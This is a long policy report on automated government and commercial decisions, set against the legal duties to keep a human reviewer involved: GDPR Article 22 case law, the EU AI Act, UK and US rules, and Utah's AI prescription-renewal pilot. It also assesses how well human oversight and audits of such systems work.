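People first need to know that an agency has accused them. Robodebt letters went to addresses that former claimants had left years earlier, and the department calculated debts because people did not reply. Michigan's state auditor found that in 2014 the state's unemployment agency had not given people adequate notice of fraud accusations, so they could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

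A letter is little help if it doesn't give reasons. Robodebt notices did not show how the department had calculated the debt. People who saw only the total might have assumed they had forgotten something, but they could have seen the mistake at once if they had known that the department had spread a year's wages over 26 fortnights. Some people confirmed that their annual wages were correct without being warned that the department would then average them.

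People also need access to the data. Employers and the tax office held wage records that claimants had lost, and the department had legal powers to ask employers for more detail. It could therefore find out what someone had earned five years ago much more easily than the claimant could. Making claimants prove their earnings saved the department work, but also made false debts more likely to go uncorrected.

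Finally, an appeal has to come before the agency takes the money, because a refund years later doesn't undo a missed rent payment. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Services Australia generally not recover a debt while the person disputes it. It also recommended a clear route to review, plain-language explanations of automated decisions, and access for independent experts to the rules and algorithms. Michigan's unemployment agency similarly committed to keep delaying collection while an appeal was pending (State of Michigan, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases*, 2017).

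Delaying collection has a drawback for an agency, because some people who owe money will appeal to gain time. But if most of the accusations are false, as they were when MiDAS acted alone, immediate collection mostly takes money from people who don't owe it.

A right of appeal doesn't help someone who is still waiting for a decision. According to Michigan Capitol Confidential, a later state audit found that in December 2022 the unemployment agency had about 800,000 open fraud investigations and had made no payments related to nearly 80% of them. Many of those claims may have been fraudulent, but any honest claimants were waiting for money and had no finding to appeal.

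Individual appeals can also leave a bad rule in place. In Michigan, only 8% of the fraud findings that people appealed were upheld, a strong sign that something was wrong with the system. In Australia, the government cancelled the debts in both of Victoria Legal Aid's test cases before the court could hear arguments. According to Victoria Legal Aid, Amato's case still ended with court orders, after the government conceded that the averaging was unlawful. An agency that corrects the decisions people challenge, without investigating why so many of the challenges succeed, will keep making the same mistake with everyone else.

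### Newer systems

Some agencies now use models to find people they should help. Since July 2025, Amsterdam has used one to identify requests for local tax relief that qualify, with an employee making the final decision, according to the *Discharge advice tool* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register. The entry is the city's own description, not an independent audit. Still, the system's purpose alone makes it less dangerous than MiDAS, because a wrong recommendation to grant relief costs the city some money and doesn't accuse anyone of fraud.

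Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses a tool that suggests how to match claims for a sickness and disability benefit with medical profiles. An employee reviews each case and decides whether to award the benefit. But according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch, the department acknowledges in its own risk assessment that this review could become less meaningful if employees simply accept the tool's suggestions.

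## Legal duties to keep a person in the decision

An employee decides each award when Britain's disability-benefit tool is used, and many laws now require something similar. Researchers who compare formulas with experts want to know which makes fewer mistakes, but under most of these laws the first question is whether a person took part in the decision.

### The European ban on fully automated decisions

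The best-known rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The preamble's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. The law, whose official title is *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), allows such decisions in three situations:

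- The decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the institution.
- EU or national law authorises it and includes suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

If the institution relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, held that national laws authorising automated decisions must provide the same rights. The ruling also treats Article 22 as a prohibition, so an institution can break it even if nobody complains.

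The GDPR's preamble mentions fraud and tax evasion as areas where national law may authorise automated decisions. Article 22 might therefore allow a European version of Michigan's fraud system, but the law authorising it would have to let claimants reach a person and dispute the finding.

Article 22 doesn't mention accuracy. Suppose a bank's model wrongly refuses 40 of every 1,000 good borrowers, and its loan officers wrongly refuse 60. Unless an exception applies, the bank may not let the model decide alone, but it may leave every decision to the loan officers. The preamble calls for sound statistical methods and low error rates when institutions profile people, but it sets no such standard for a loan officer's unaided judgment.

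### When a score is already the decision

The 2023 ruling concerned SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the company to tell her what data it held about her and to erase some that she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but it treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

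SCHUFA argued that only the lender had made a decision, but the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. On that view, nobody would have owed the applicant a full explanation. The CJEU closed this gap by ruling that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low.

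The CJEU did not say how often a lender has to follow a score before the ruling applies. It probably covers a bank that refuses 98 of every 100 people with low scores, but might not cover one that refuses 60 after examining each file. The ruling can also cover an accurate score more easily than an inaccurate one, because loan officers have more reason to follow it. A similar argument could apply to shared hiring software, like the software in *Mobley v. Workday*, if employers nearly always reject the applicants it ranks low.

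A separate rule already in German law comes closer to testing accuracy. It permits the use of credit scores only if a recognised statistical method shows that the data are relevant to the predicted behaviour. But the rule does not require a comparison with loan officers. The referring court also doubted that it satisfied Article 22, because it covers only the use of a score, not its production.

### What an explanation has to contain

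A second case concerned what people can learn about an automated decision. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit too weak. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her showed very good credit. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she should receive her data, the formula, the value the firm had given her on each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted her to see other scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could check the firm's account.

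*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's summary of its ruling in case C-203/22, reports that a firm that assesses a customer's credit automatically must describe the procedure it actually used so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. The court suggested that the firm could explain how different data would have changed the result. For example, it might tell a customer that she would have got the contract if she had lived at the same address for two more years.

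It is easy to work out how changing one fact would affect a short points score. A firm whose model has several thousand variables can also change one fact and run the model again, but the answer may depend on everything else in the customer's file. It may therefore be of little use to other customers, or even to the same customer a year later.

A firm that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law can't exempt all trade secrets. According to the CJEU, the main purpose of the right to an explanation is to let people contest automated decisions, which they can't do properly without knowing the reasons.

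### A fine for deactivating drivers

In August 2026, the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking Article 22, the largest such penalty in this report. Uber's systems had deactivated drivers' accounts because of suspected fraud or low customer ratings, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case. The Dutch authority found that no person had taken part in these decisions, which stopped drivers from earning money on the platform. The case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in France.

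The conduct dated from 2018 to 2022, and the authority says Uber has since changed its practices, according to Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers* (2026). The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automation. Uber has appealed. It denies ever automating permanent deactivations and says suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, according to CNA's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

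The authority based the fine on Uber's turnover, and IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) puts it at 1.85% of the company's worldwide turnover in 2025. The number of drivers matters to whether the fine is fair, but neither that number nor the software's accuracy affects whether Uber broke Article 22. Unless an exception applied, Uber would have broken the law even if every driver it suspected had been cheating.

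In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 that AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, describes as a move away from a general ban. An early draft compromise among member states dropped these changes, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a digital-rights group that opposed them.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act also covers many decisions that a person formally makes. Its Annex III lists uses that it treats as high-risk, including tools for hiring, credit, public benefits, policing and courts. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

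- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it isn't working properly;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it.

Article 26 requires institutions that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An overseer who can override a benefits score but doesn't know what it measures would not meet this standard. Institutions must also tell people when a system makes or helps make decisions about them. Neither article requires an agency to check whether its staff's overrides make decisions more accurate. An agency could train its staff well and still have overseers like the bail judges who did worse than their algorithm.

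Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an institution bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system. The decision must have legal effects or affect them to a similar degree, and they must believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The institution has to explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the protections in Article 22 of the GDPR, this right applies even when a person makes the final decision.

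The main rules for high-risk systems, including these duties, were due to start in August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to one in May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The requirements for Annex III systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Until then, applicants rejected by a hiring tool will have to rely mainly on the GDPR and discrimination law.

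### Britain's looser rule

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. UK organisations may now generally make significant decisions entirely by computer, which the EU still bans with some exceptions. The UK keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Organisations must tell people about these automated decisions and let them respond, ask for human intervention and contest the result.

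British law treats a decision as automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement". To judge whether there was, an organisation has to consider how far it reached the decision through profiling, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A manager's signature on a computer's recommendation therefore shouldn't count as meaningful involvement by itself.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, examined how employers apply this idea in recruitment. According to Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026), the ICO found that automation had benefits, especially early in hiring, but that employers needed to be more open about it, involve people more consistently and check better for bias. It also found that some recruiters did not realise they were automating decisions.

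Suppose software ranks 500 job applicants, and a recruiter carefully reads the top 50 applications and chooses whom to interview. The recruiter may feel that a person has made every decision, but nobody has looked at the other 450 applications, so the software has in effect rejected those applicants.

The ICO expects employers to test regularly for bias, review the results monthly, and explain how applicants can challenge a decision or ask for human review. A general statement or a link to another company's privacy policy is unlikely to be enough. When the ICO asked employers to review their systems, its detailed advice on what counts as meaningful human involvement was still in draft. That advice is part of its guidance on automated decisions, which was open for consultation until 29 May 2026.

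### American rules

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. The best-known court decision is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores when sentencing. Eric Loomis had received a six-year prison sentence after COMPAS rated him high-risk. He argued that the sentencing court had violated his right to due process, partly because the developer kept the weights secret and he could not test whether the score was accurate.

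The court rejected his appeal in 2016 but set limits. A judge may not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and must give other reasons for the sentence. Reports that include a score must warn judges about several problems:

- The developer doesn't disclose how it weighs the factors.
- Nobody had yet validated the score on people in Wisconsin.
- Some studies had raised concerns that it rates minority defendants as high-risk too often.
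- It needs regular checking and updating as populations change.
- Its developers did not design it for sentencing.

These warnings are sensible and cover several of the premises behind relying on a model, but they give a judge little idea of how much to discount a particular score. The Wisconsin court let the sentencing judge see Loomis's score even though Loomis could not examine its weights. It reasoned in part that he could check many of the facts that went into the score. The CJEU later required more in its credit case, which concerned an Austrian customer's €10 phone contract. The firm had to explain how it used the customer's data.

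An April 2025 White House memo created a category of "high-impact" AI for American federal agencies, covering uses whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. According to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'*, agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it and train its users. Where appropriate, they must also offer people a timely human review and a chance to appeal.

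Agencies decide for themselves which uses belong in the category, and the results differ widely.

| Agency | Share of listed AI uses marked high-impact in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 59% |
| Justice | 36% |
| Homeland Security | 23% |
| Health and Human Services | under 1% (two of nearly 450) |
| NASA | under 1% (one of 425) |

NASA's figure is not very surprising, since most of its work doesn't involve decisions about individuals. The health department's figure is harder to explain, because the memo presumes that uses with significant effects on health and safety are high-impact. FedScoop notes that the list doesn't contain enough information to show that the department misclassified anything, and the department did not answer its questions.

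One entry shows how much depends on the words "principal basis". The department uses a system to extract information about parents from the notices border officials send when they separate a child from a parent. In 2024 it listed this use as affecting safety, but in 2025 it decided the system was not high-impact because the system only extracts facts and its output isn't a principal basis for decisions. That may be right if staff check each notice. If they don't, and the system misses a parent's phone number, the omission could delay contact with the family even though the system made no recommendation. The department also plans to use AI for a "first cut at scoring" scholarship essays, and did not treat this use as even presumptively high-impact. If nobody reads the essays with low scores, the AI's score will be final for those essays.

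State laws cover narrower decisions. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to individually review a claim or request for advance approval before a health insurer denies it as medically unnecessary. The director must use independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on someone else's recommendation, according to Knight's *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, an article produced by a company that sells software to insurers. Insurers can still use software to gather records, apply rules and recommend denials.

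The law seems to respond to a real problem, since Knight describes reviewers at large insurers who examine the most complex cases and approve the rest of the software's recommendations in batches. Even with individual review, a medical director who had 400 denials to review in an eight-hour day would have only 72 seconds for each. The requirement applies only to denials, which makes sense if wrongly refusing treatment is worse than wrongly paying for it.

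In September 2026 California adopted a law against dismissals decided by AI alone. As with Article 22, its effect will depend partly on what a manager must do for a dismissal to count as partly a human decision.

### When adding a reviewer removes rights

A rule that applies only to fully automated decisions gives institutions a reason to add a reviewer, however little that reviewer does. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, describes the result in medicine. Suppose software estimates an 87% chance that a spot on a patient's lung scan is cancer, and a radiologist accepts the estimate. Because the radiologist formally makes the diagnosis, Article 22 probably doesn't apply, and the patient has a weaker legal claim to an explanation than if the software had decided alone. The radiologist may know only the score and which part of the image influenced it.

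Ankolekar thinks the AI Act gives patients another legal basis for an explanation, but this is uncertain because Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III, such as those for emergency triage and eligibility for public health care. Much diagnostic software is high-risk under a different part of the act, as a medical device, so the right may not apply to it.

One answer is to count only meaningful human review, by a person with the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome. The National Law Review reads the GDPR similarly and warns that routine approval of a system's recommendation is unlikely to satisfy it. Another answer, from the CJEU's 2023 ruling on credit scores, is that the score itself can count as the decision. But the court was especially concerned about a gap between the company that calculated the score and the company that used it. It is less clear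 how the ruling applies when a single hospital or agency both runs the model and employs the reviewer.

The rules therefore differ in how easily a nominal reviewer could take a decision outside them.

| Rule | What brings a decision under it | Effect of adding a nominal reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Based solely on automated processing | Should make no difference, but gives the institution an argument |
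| UK law | No meaningful human involvement | Should make no difference |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Based on the output of an Annex III system | None |
| US federal memo | Output is a principal basis for the decision | Could let an agency argue that the output is only advice |
| Arizona | Denial for lack of medical necessity | None, as every such denial needs individual review |

Even where a nominal reviewer shouldn't count as human involvement, someone has to find out what the reviewer did. A rejected applicant sees a name at the bottom of a letter and can't tell whether that person spent ten minutes on the application or approved 200 rejections at once. Regulators can demand records of how long reviews took and how often reviewers changed the result, but they usually have to open an investigation first. Under rules like Article 86, people can get an explanation without proving that the reviewer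 did nothing.

### Reasons for the duty that do not depend on accuracy

The laws have purposes besides accuracy. If they didn't, it would be odd to require human decisions without first checking whether people decide better. The lawyer Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* connects Article 22 with human dignity and describes it as protection against becoming the "mere object" of a machine's decision. On this view, someone who may lose a job or a home is owed the attention of a person who can listen and take responsibility, which a more accurate model wouldn't provide.

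But dignity is also a reason to care about accuracy, because jailing a harmless man is an indignity whether a judge or a model made the mistake. A clerk who applies a fixed rule and refuses to hear any explanation also treats people as objects, so dignity supports a right to a hearing more clearly than a requirement that a person make every decision. Information may also be part of the remedy. *Right to explanation*, a legal commentary on the GDPR and the AI Act, argues that the best way to keep an opaque decision from reducing someone to an object is to tell them the criteria, or what would have changed the result.

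The second reason is that people should be able to contest decisions about them. Suppose a model is right in 950 of 1,000 benefit decisions and officials are right in 900. The agency has a good reason to use the model, but 50 people still get a wrong decision. Some of them may know about a broken-leg fact, such as a hospital stay that explains a missed appointment. The model can't take that fact into account unless they have a way to report it. Even someone who got a correct decision has an interest in seeing that the agency followed the law.

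The same is true of the 100 people whose cases the officials would have got wrong, so the argument for contestability applies to any important decision, automated or not. Automated decisions may need stronger safeguards because one faulty rule can affect thousands of people in the same way, and there may be no official who remembers the case and can explain it.

Neither reason clearly favours the EU's ban over Britain's approach, as long as people can reach someone with the power to change the result. The difference matters most for people who never ask for a human review. Most people in Robodebt's pilot never contacted the department, so a review available only on request would probably not have helped them.

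## Who answers for a decision, and what review can achieve

When a law requires a person to review automated decisions, that person is supposed to catch the model's mistakes and answer for the result. Reviewers who can't catch the mistakes may still be blamed when something goes wrong.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on how people should oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by computer, 14 stress that staff keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. His argument has six steps:

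1. Governments allow risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees them.
2. The condition protects the public only if overseers can tell when the algorithm is wrong.
3. Most of the evidence suggests that they can't.
4. The condition therefore makes flawed algorithms look safe without making them safer.
5. When an algorithm causes harm, agency leaders and vendors can blame the overseer.
6. Governments should therefore make agencies justify each algorithm, and any human oversight of it, before they use it.

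For the third step, Green relies on research like the studies of automation bias and overrides described earlier. He adds that London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it, and explaining an algorithm's output can make people trust the algorithm more even when it is wrong. He thinks the task is part of the problem. An agency buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to find its mistakes.

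His example of the fifth step is a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after a false facial-recognition match. The vendors and the police chief blamed careless detective work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and he and the vendors had chosen to put it into use.

The third step is well supported as a statement about averages. But Green concedes that Allegheny's child-welfare workers caught many faulty scores, and that people use algorithms better when they have to write down their own answer first. The fourth step has less support. It implies that officials would have examined these systems more closely without a promise of human oversight. Green gives examples of such promises but doesn't measure their effect. One example is *Loomis*, where the court upheld the sentence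 because the judge would have imposed it without the COMPAS score, though Green points out that there is no reason to use a score that never changes a decision.

Green's alternative has two stages. An agency would first publish a written case for using the algorithm, with evidence that the planned oversight works. Developers would test the oversight with laypeople, then with practitioners, and the agency would keep monitoring it after launch. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan, as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, does with surveillance technology. Green would ban some uses outright. For the rest, the algorithm's role would depend on how trustworthy tests have shown it to be and how much discretion the decision needs.

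| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only the algorithm | People, with the algorithm only if tests show that it helps |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | People, with the algorithm only if tests show that it helps | People alone |

One objection is that Green puts the burden of proof almost entirely on the algorithm. Where the evidence for it is missing, people decide by default, even if they would fail the same test. A parole board whose predictions were no better than chance could carry on. Green does say that rejecting an algorithm need not mean keeping the current system, but his procedure doesn't require anyone to test the people who already make the decisions.

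Public approval also works only if officials give honest information, and the Robodebt proposal went to cabinet without the lawyers' doubts about averaging. Green argues that even effective oversight would help to legitimise unjust algorithms. That is a fair worry about a system that no government should run, however accurate it is. But effective oversight would improve an ordinary benefits score, which is a good reason to see the score as more legitimate.

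### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the title phrase for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology by leaving the nearest human with the blame.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level that mattered, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but managers had known for weeks about the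 faulty pipe that set it off and had kept the reactor running. The concept is therefore a reason to ask who else could have prevented the harm, though it does not excuse every operator.

Doctors may be in a similar position. In *Clinician in the loop* (*BMJ*, 2026), Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe a specialist who judges a lump in a patient's thyroid to be a harmless cyst, while the software flags it as probable cancer. Following the software may lead to a needless biopsy, but rejecting it means more paperwork, a worried patient, and the risk of a lawsuit if the software was right. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that regulators who tell doctors to approve every output have moved responsibility for the software's safety from its developers to doctors who are already short of time.

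Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary in *npj Digital Medicine* that lists four things a reviewer needs: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and a practical way to intervene. The thyroid specialist has the authority, but may not have the time or know how often the software is wrong about lumps like this one. A hospital could use the four conditions to find reviewers who oversee the software in name only. Meeting the conditions wouldn't prove that review helps, since bail judges had full authority to override their algorithm and most of them made its predictions worse.

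### Why doctors may follow advice they doubt

A malpractice case usually depends on whether the doctor gave the care that a reasonably competent doctor would have given. Software adds a written second opinion to the record.

| | Doctor follows the software | Doctor rejects the software |
|---|---|---|
| Software is right | Correct care | Missed disease, with a recorded warning |
| Software is wrong | Harmful or needless care, with the doctor's approval | Correct care that the doctor had to justify |

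Few courts have dealt with such cases, so the best evidence comes from experiments with people acting as jurors. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer gave about 2,000 American adults a story about a doctor who received treatment advice from a computer (*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2021). Participants judged the doctor more favourably for following a recommendation of standard care, but rejecting a recommendation of unusual care gave the doctor no similar protection. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, participants were more likely to side against a radiologist who had missed a disease if software had flagged it. Real jurors hear experts and argue with one another, so these results show which way jurors would probably lean but don't predict how a trial would end.

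Suppose a specialist overrides 100 warnings of cancer and is right 97 times. Nobody sues over the 97 biopsies that didn't happen, but each of the three missed cancers comes with a warning that the specialist dismissed. A specialist who fears liability might therefore order all 100 biopsies and become a worse check on the software, which is the opposite of what the law is meant to achieve by having a reviewer.

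### Utah's plan to phase out the reviewer

Utah is testing what happens when the reviewer gradually leaves. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend particular rules for companies that want to try out AI, and in January 2026 it announced a one-year pilot with Doctronic, a health-technology company. A patient who wants to renew a prescription answers a chatbot's questions, and the system checks a national pharmacy database. It covers about 190 common drugs, and it can't start a new treatment, change one or handle controlled substances. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) describes three phases:

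1. A doctor approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. The AI issues the renewal, and a doctor reviews it soon afterwards.
3. The AI renews prescriptions largely by itself, and doctors check a random sample.

Accounts of the second phase differ. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10% of cases, while the state's letter doesn't mention sampling until the third phase. The difference is large for patients, because under the first account nobody would check 90% of renewals.

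In May, the state published results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a doctor. The published percentages give the following counts for every 1,000 requests.

| What the AI did | What the reviewing doctor thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | Wanted more information | 65 |
| Sent the case to a doctor | Agreed | 193 |
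| Sent the case to a doctor | Thought the AI too cautious | 87 |

The doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. A second doctor reviewed the disputed ones, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. That figure favours the AI, because only the disputed renewals got a second opinion. A second doctor would probably have disputed some of the 655 approvals too. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, adds that doctors agreed with the AI as often as with one another. This is a reasonable defence of the AI, but it also means one doctor's approval is a noisy test of it.

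The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has since started an independent evaluation. The doctors also judged each renewal on the information the AI had collected, so if the chatbot failed to ask about dizziness, the doctor might approve the renewal for the same reason the AI did. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers this kind of gap and whether to make the pilot depend on access to patients' existing health records. The slides list better access to records among the changes to the pilot.

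Rare harms are even harder to find. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported in January that doctors would check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the AI handled that class alone. If none of the 250 caused serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. The article also reports the company's claim that its AI matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, but urgent care is a different task from renewing prescriptions.

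About three months into the pilot, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and the company had rated the AI's disagreements with doctors as minor-to-moderate risks at most. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could exploit by deliberately misleading the system. The office also said it had no robust evidence of benefits yet. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) lists refill delays, missed doses, safety and cost among the things the pilot will track. These matter more than agreement with doctors, because a patient who waits two weeks for a renewal may go without the drug. But to show that the AI had improved these outcomes, the state would need to compare the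 pilot's patients with similar people who renewed in the usual way.

### The doctors' objections, and who is liable

In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. They argued that a renewal is a chance to reassess the patient, adjust the dose and look for side effects. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that none of the five people overseeing the pilot is a doctor. It also quotes the board's chair as saying that he and his colleagues learned of the pilot from the news. The state replied that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. It refused to suspend the pilot because a doctor was still approving every renewal, which is a good reason in the first phase but not in the third.

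The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, wrote to the board in June that agreement rates alone do not show that the AI can safely work unsupervised. It wants independent, peer-reviewed evidence on missed problems, medication errors and unequal effects on different patients. This seems right, though no one now asks as much of doctors who renew prescriptions. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that medicine also requires judgment, context and accountability.

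Accountability is the least settled of these. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the state agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to its contract. The contract, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring and running the service and protects the state agencies involved from claims arising from the company's work. Patients keep every legal remedy they had before. Either side can end the agreement at any time.

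But a right to sue doesn't settle what a patient would have to prove, or whether a doctor who approved the renewal would share the blame. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, finds the contract unclear on the company's accountability for injuries. She says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts haven't settled the question, mostly because nobody has brought it to them. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard as a doctor, and the state says it has updated the terms to clarify liability. However, the state has less power to discipline the AI than a careless doctor, because the AI has no licence to take away. The main sanction is to end the pilot.

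Federal regulators are unlikely to fill the gap soon, as the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). After seven months, Doctronic was still in the first phase, and Utah had set up a joint working group with the medical board. The wider experiment has grown faster. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by 9 October 2026 it included pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. Legion's AI renews some psychiatric drugs and must pass the patient to a clinician if it detects signs such as suicidal thoughts or mania, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

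### Other ways to check a system and its reviewers

A reviewer who looks at one case at a time can't see how often the model is wrong. Several other arrangements could supplement that review or, for low-risk decisions, replace much of it.

| Arrangement | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome audit | A wrong target, poor calibration, overrides that usually fail | Outcomes that nobody records |
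| Random double review | Inconsistent reviewers, errors that one of them missed | Mistakes that both reviewers share |
| Planted errors | Reviewers who approve without checking | Errors unlike the planted ones |
| Test of experts' information | Whether experts know something the record lacks | Whether they use it well enough to beat the model |
| Named accountable officer | Nothing without one of the checks above | Whatever staff don't report |
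| Developer or deployer liability | Harms serious enough for someone to sue | Small or hidden harms |

Outcome audits have the best record. They revealed the hospital programme's bias against Black patients and the bail judges' poor overrides, and no reviewer could have seen either from a single file. But audits are slow, and selective labels limit them wherever the decision itself determines which outcomes can be observed.

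Random double review is quicker. Two people check the same random batch of decisions without seeing each other's answers or, ideally, the model's. The overlap between the faults they find can be used to estimate how many both missed. Suppose the first reviewer finds 30 faulty decisions, the second finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The second reviewer caught 12 of the first one's 30, or 40%. If the second reviewer's 20 are also 40% of all the faults, the total is about 50. Together they found 38, so both missed about 12. The true number will be higher if some faults are hard for anyone to spot, for example because the chatbot never asked the crucial question.

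An agency can also test its reviewers by planting recommendations it knows are wrong and withdrawing them before they affect anyone. Allegheny's faulty scores were an accidental test of this kind, and airports run a similar one by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. If reviewers catch 12 of 40 planted errors, their catch rate is 30%, give or take about 14 percentage points. The agency must also count how many correct recommendations reviewers reject, or it will reward people who reject everything.

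*Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023), by Rohan Alur and colleagues, offers a statistical test of whether experts add anything. It pairs patients whose records look the same and swaps the doctor's predictions within each pair. If the doctor knows only what is in the record, the swaps should make no difference to accuracy on average. Suppose a doctor admitted one patient from each of 100 pairs, and only one patient in each pair needed a hospital bed. Guessing would get about 50 pairs right. A doctor who got 65 right would almost certainly have known something more, because guessing would do that well less than once in 500 attempts. When the researchers applied the test to emergency patients with internal bleeding, they found that doctors were using information missing from a standard risk score, although the score was arguably more accurate overall. As with the better bail judges, the next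 step would be to record what the doctors know.

Naming one senior person who answers for the system is easy, but the evidence that it helps is mostly anecdotal. Amsterdam's Rutger Groot Wassink could stop the welfare pilot because he was in charge of it and had its test results. Robodebt had senior officials too, and some of them misled others about it. An officer who can't see the vendor's data or switch off the system would only take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

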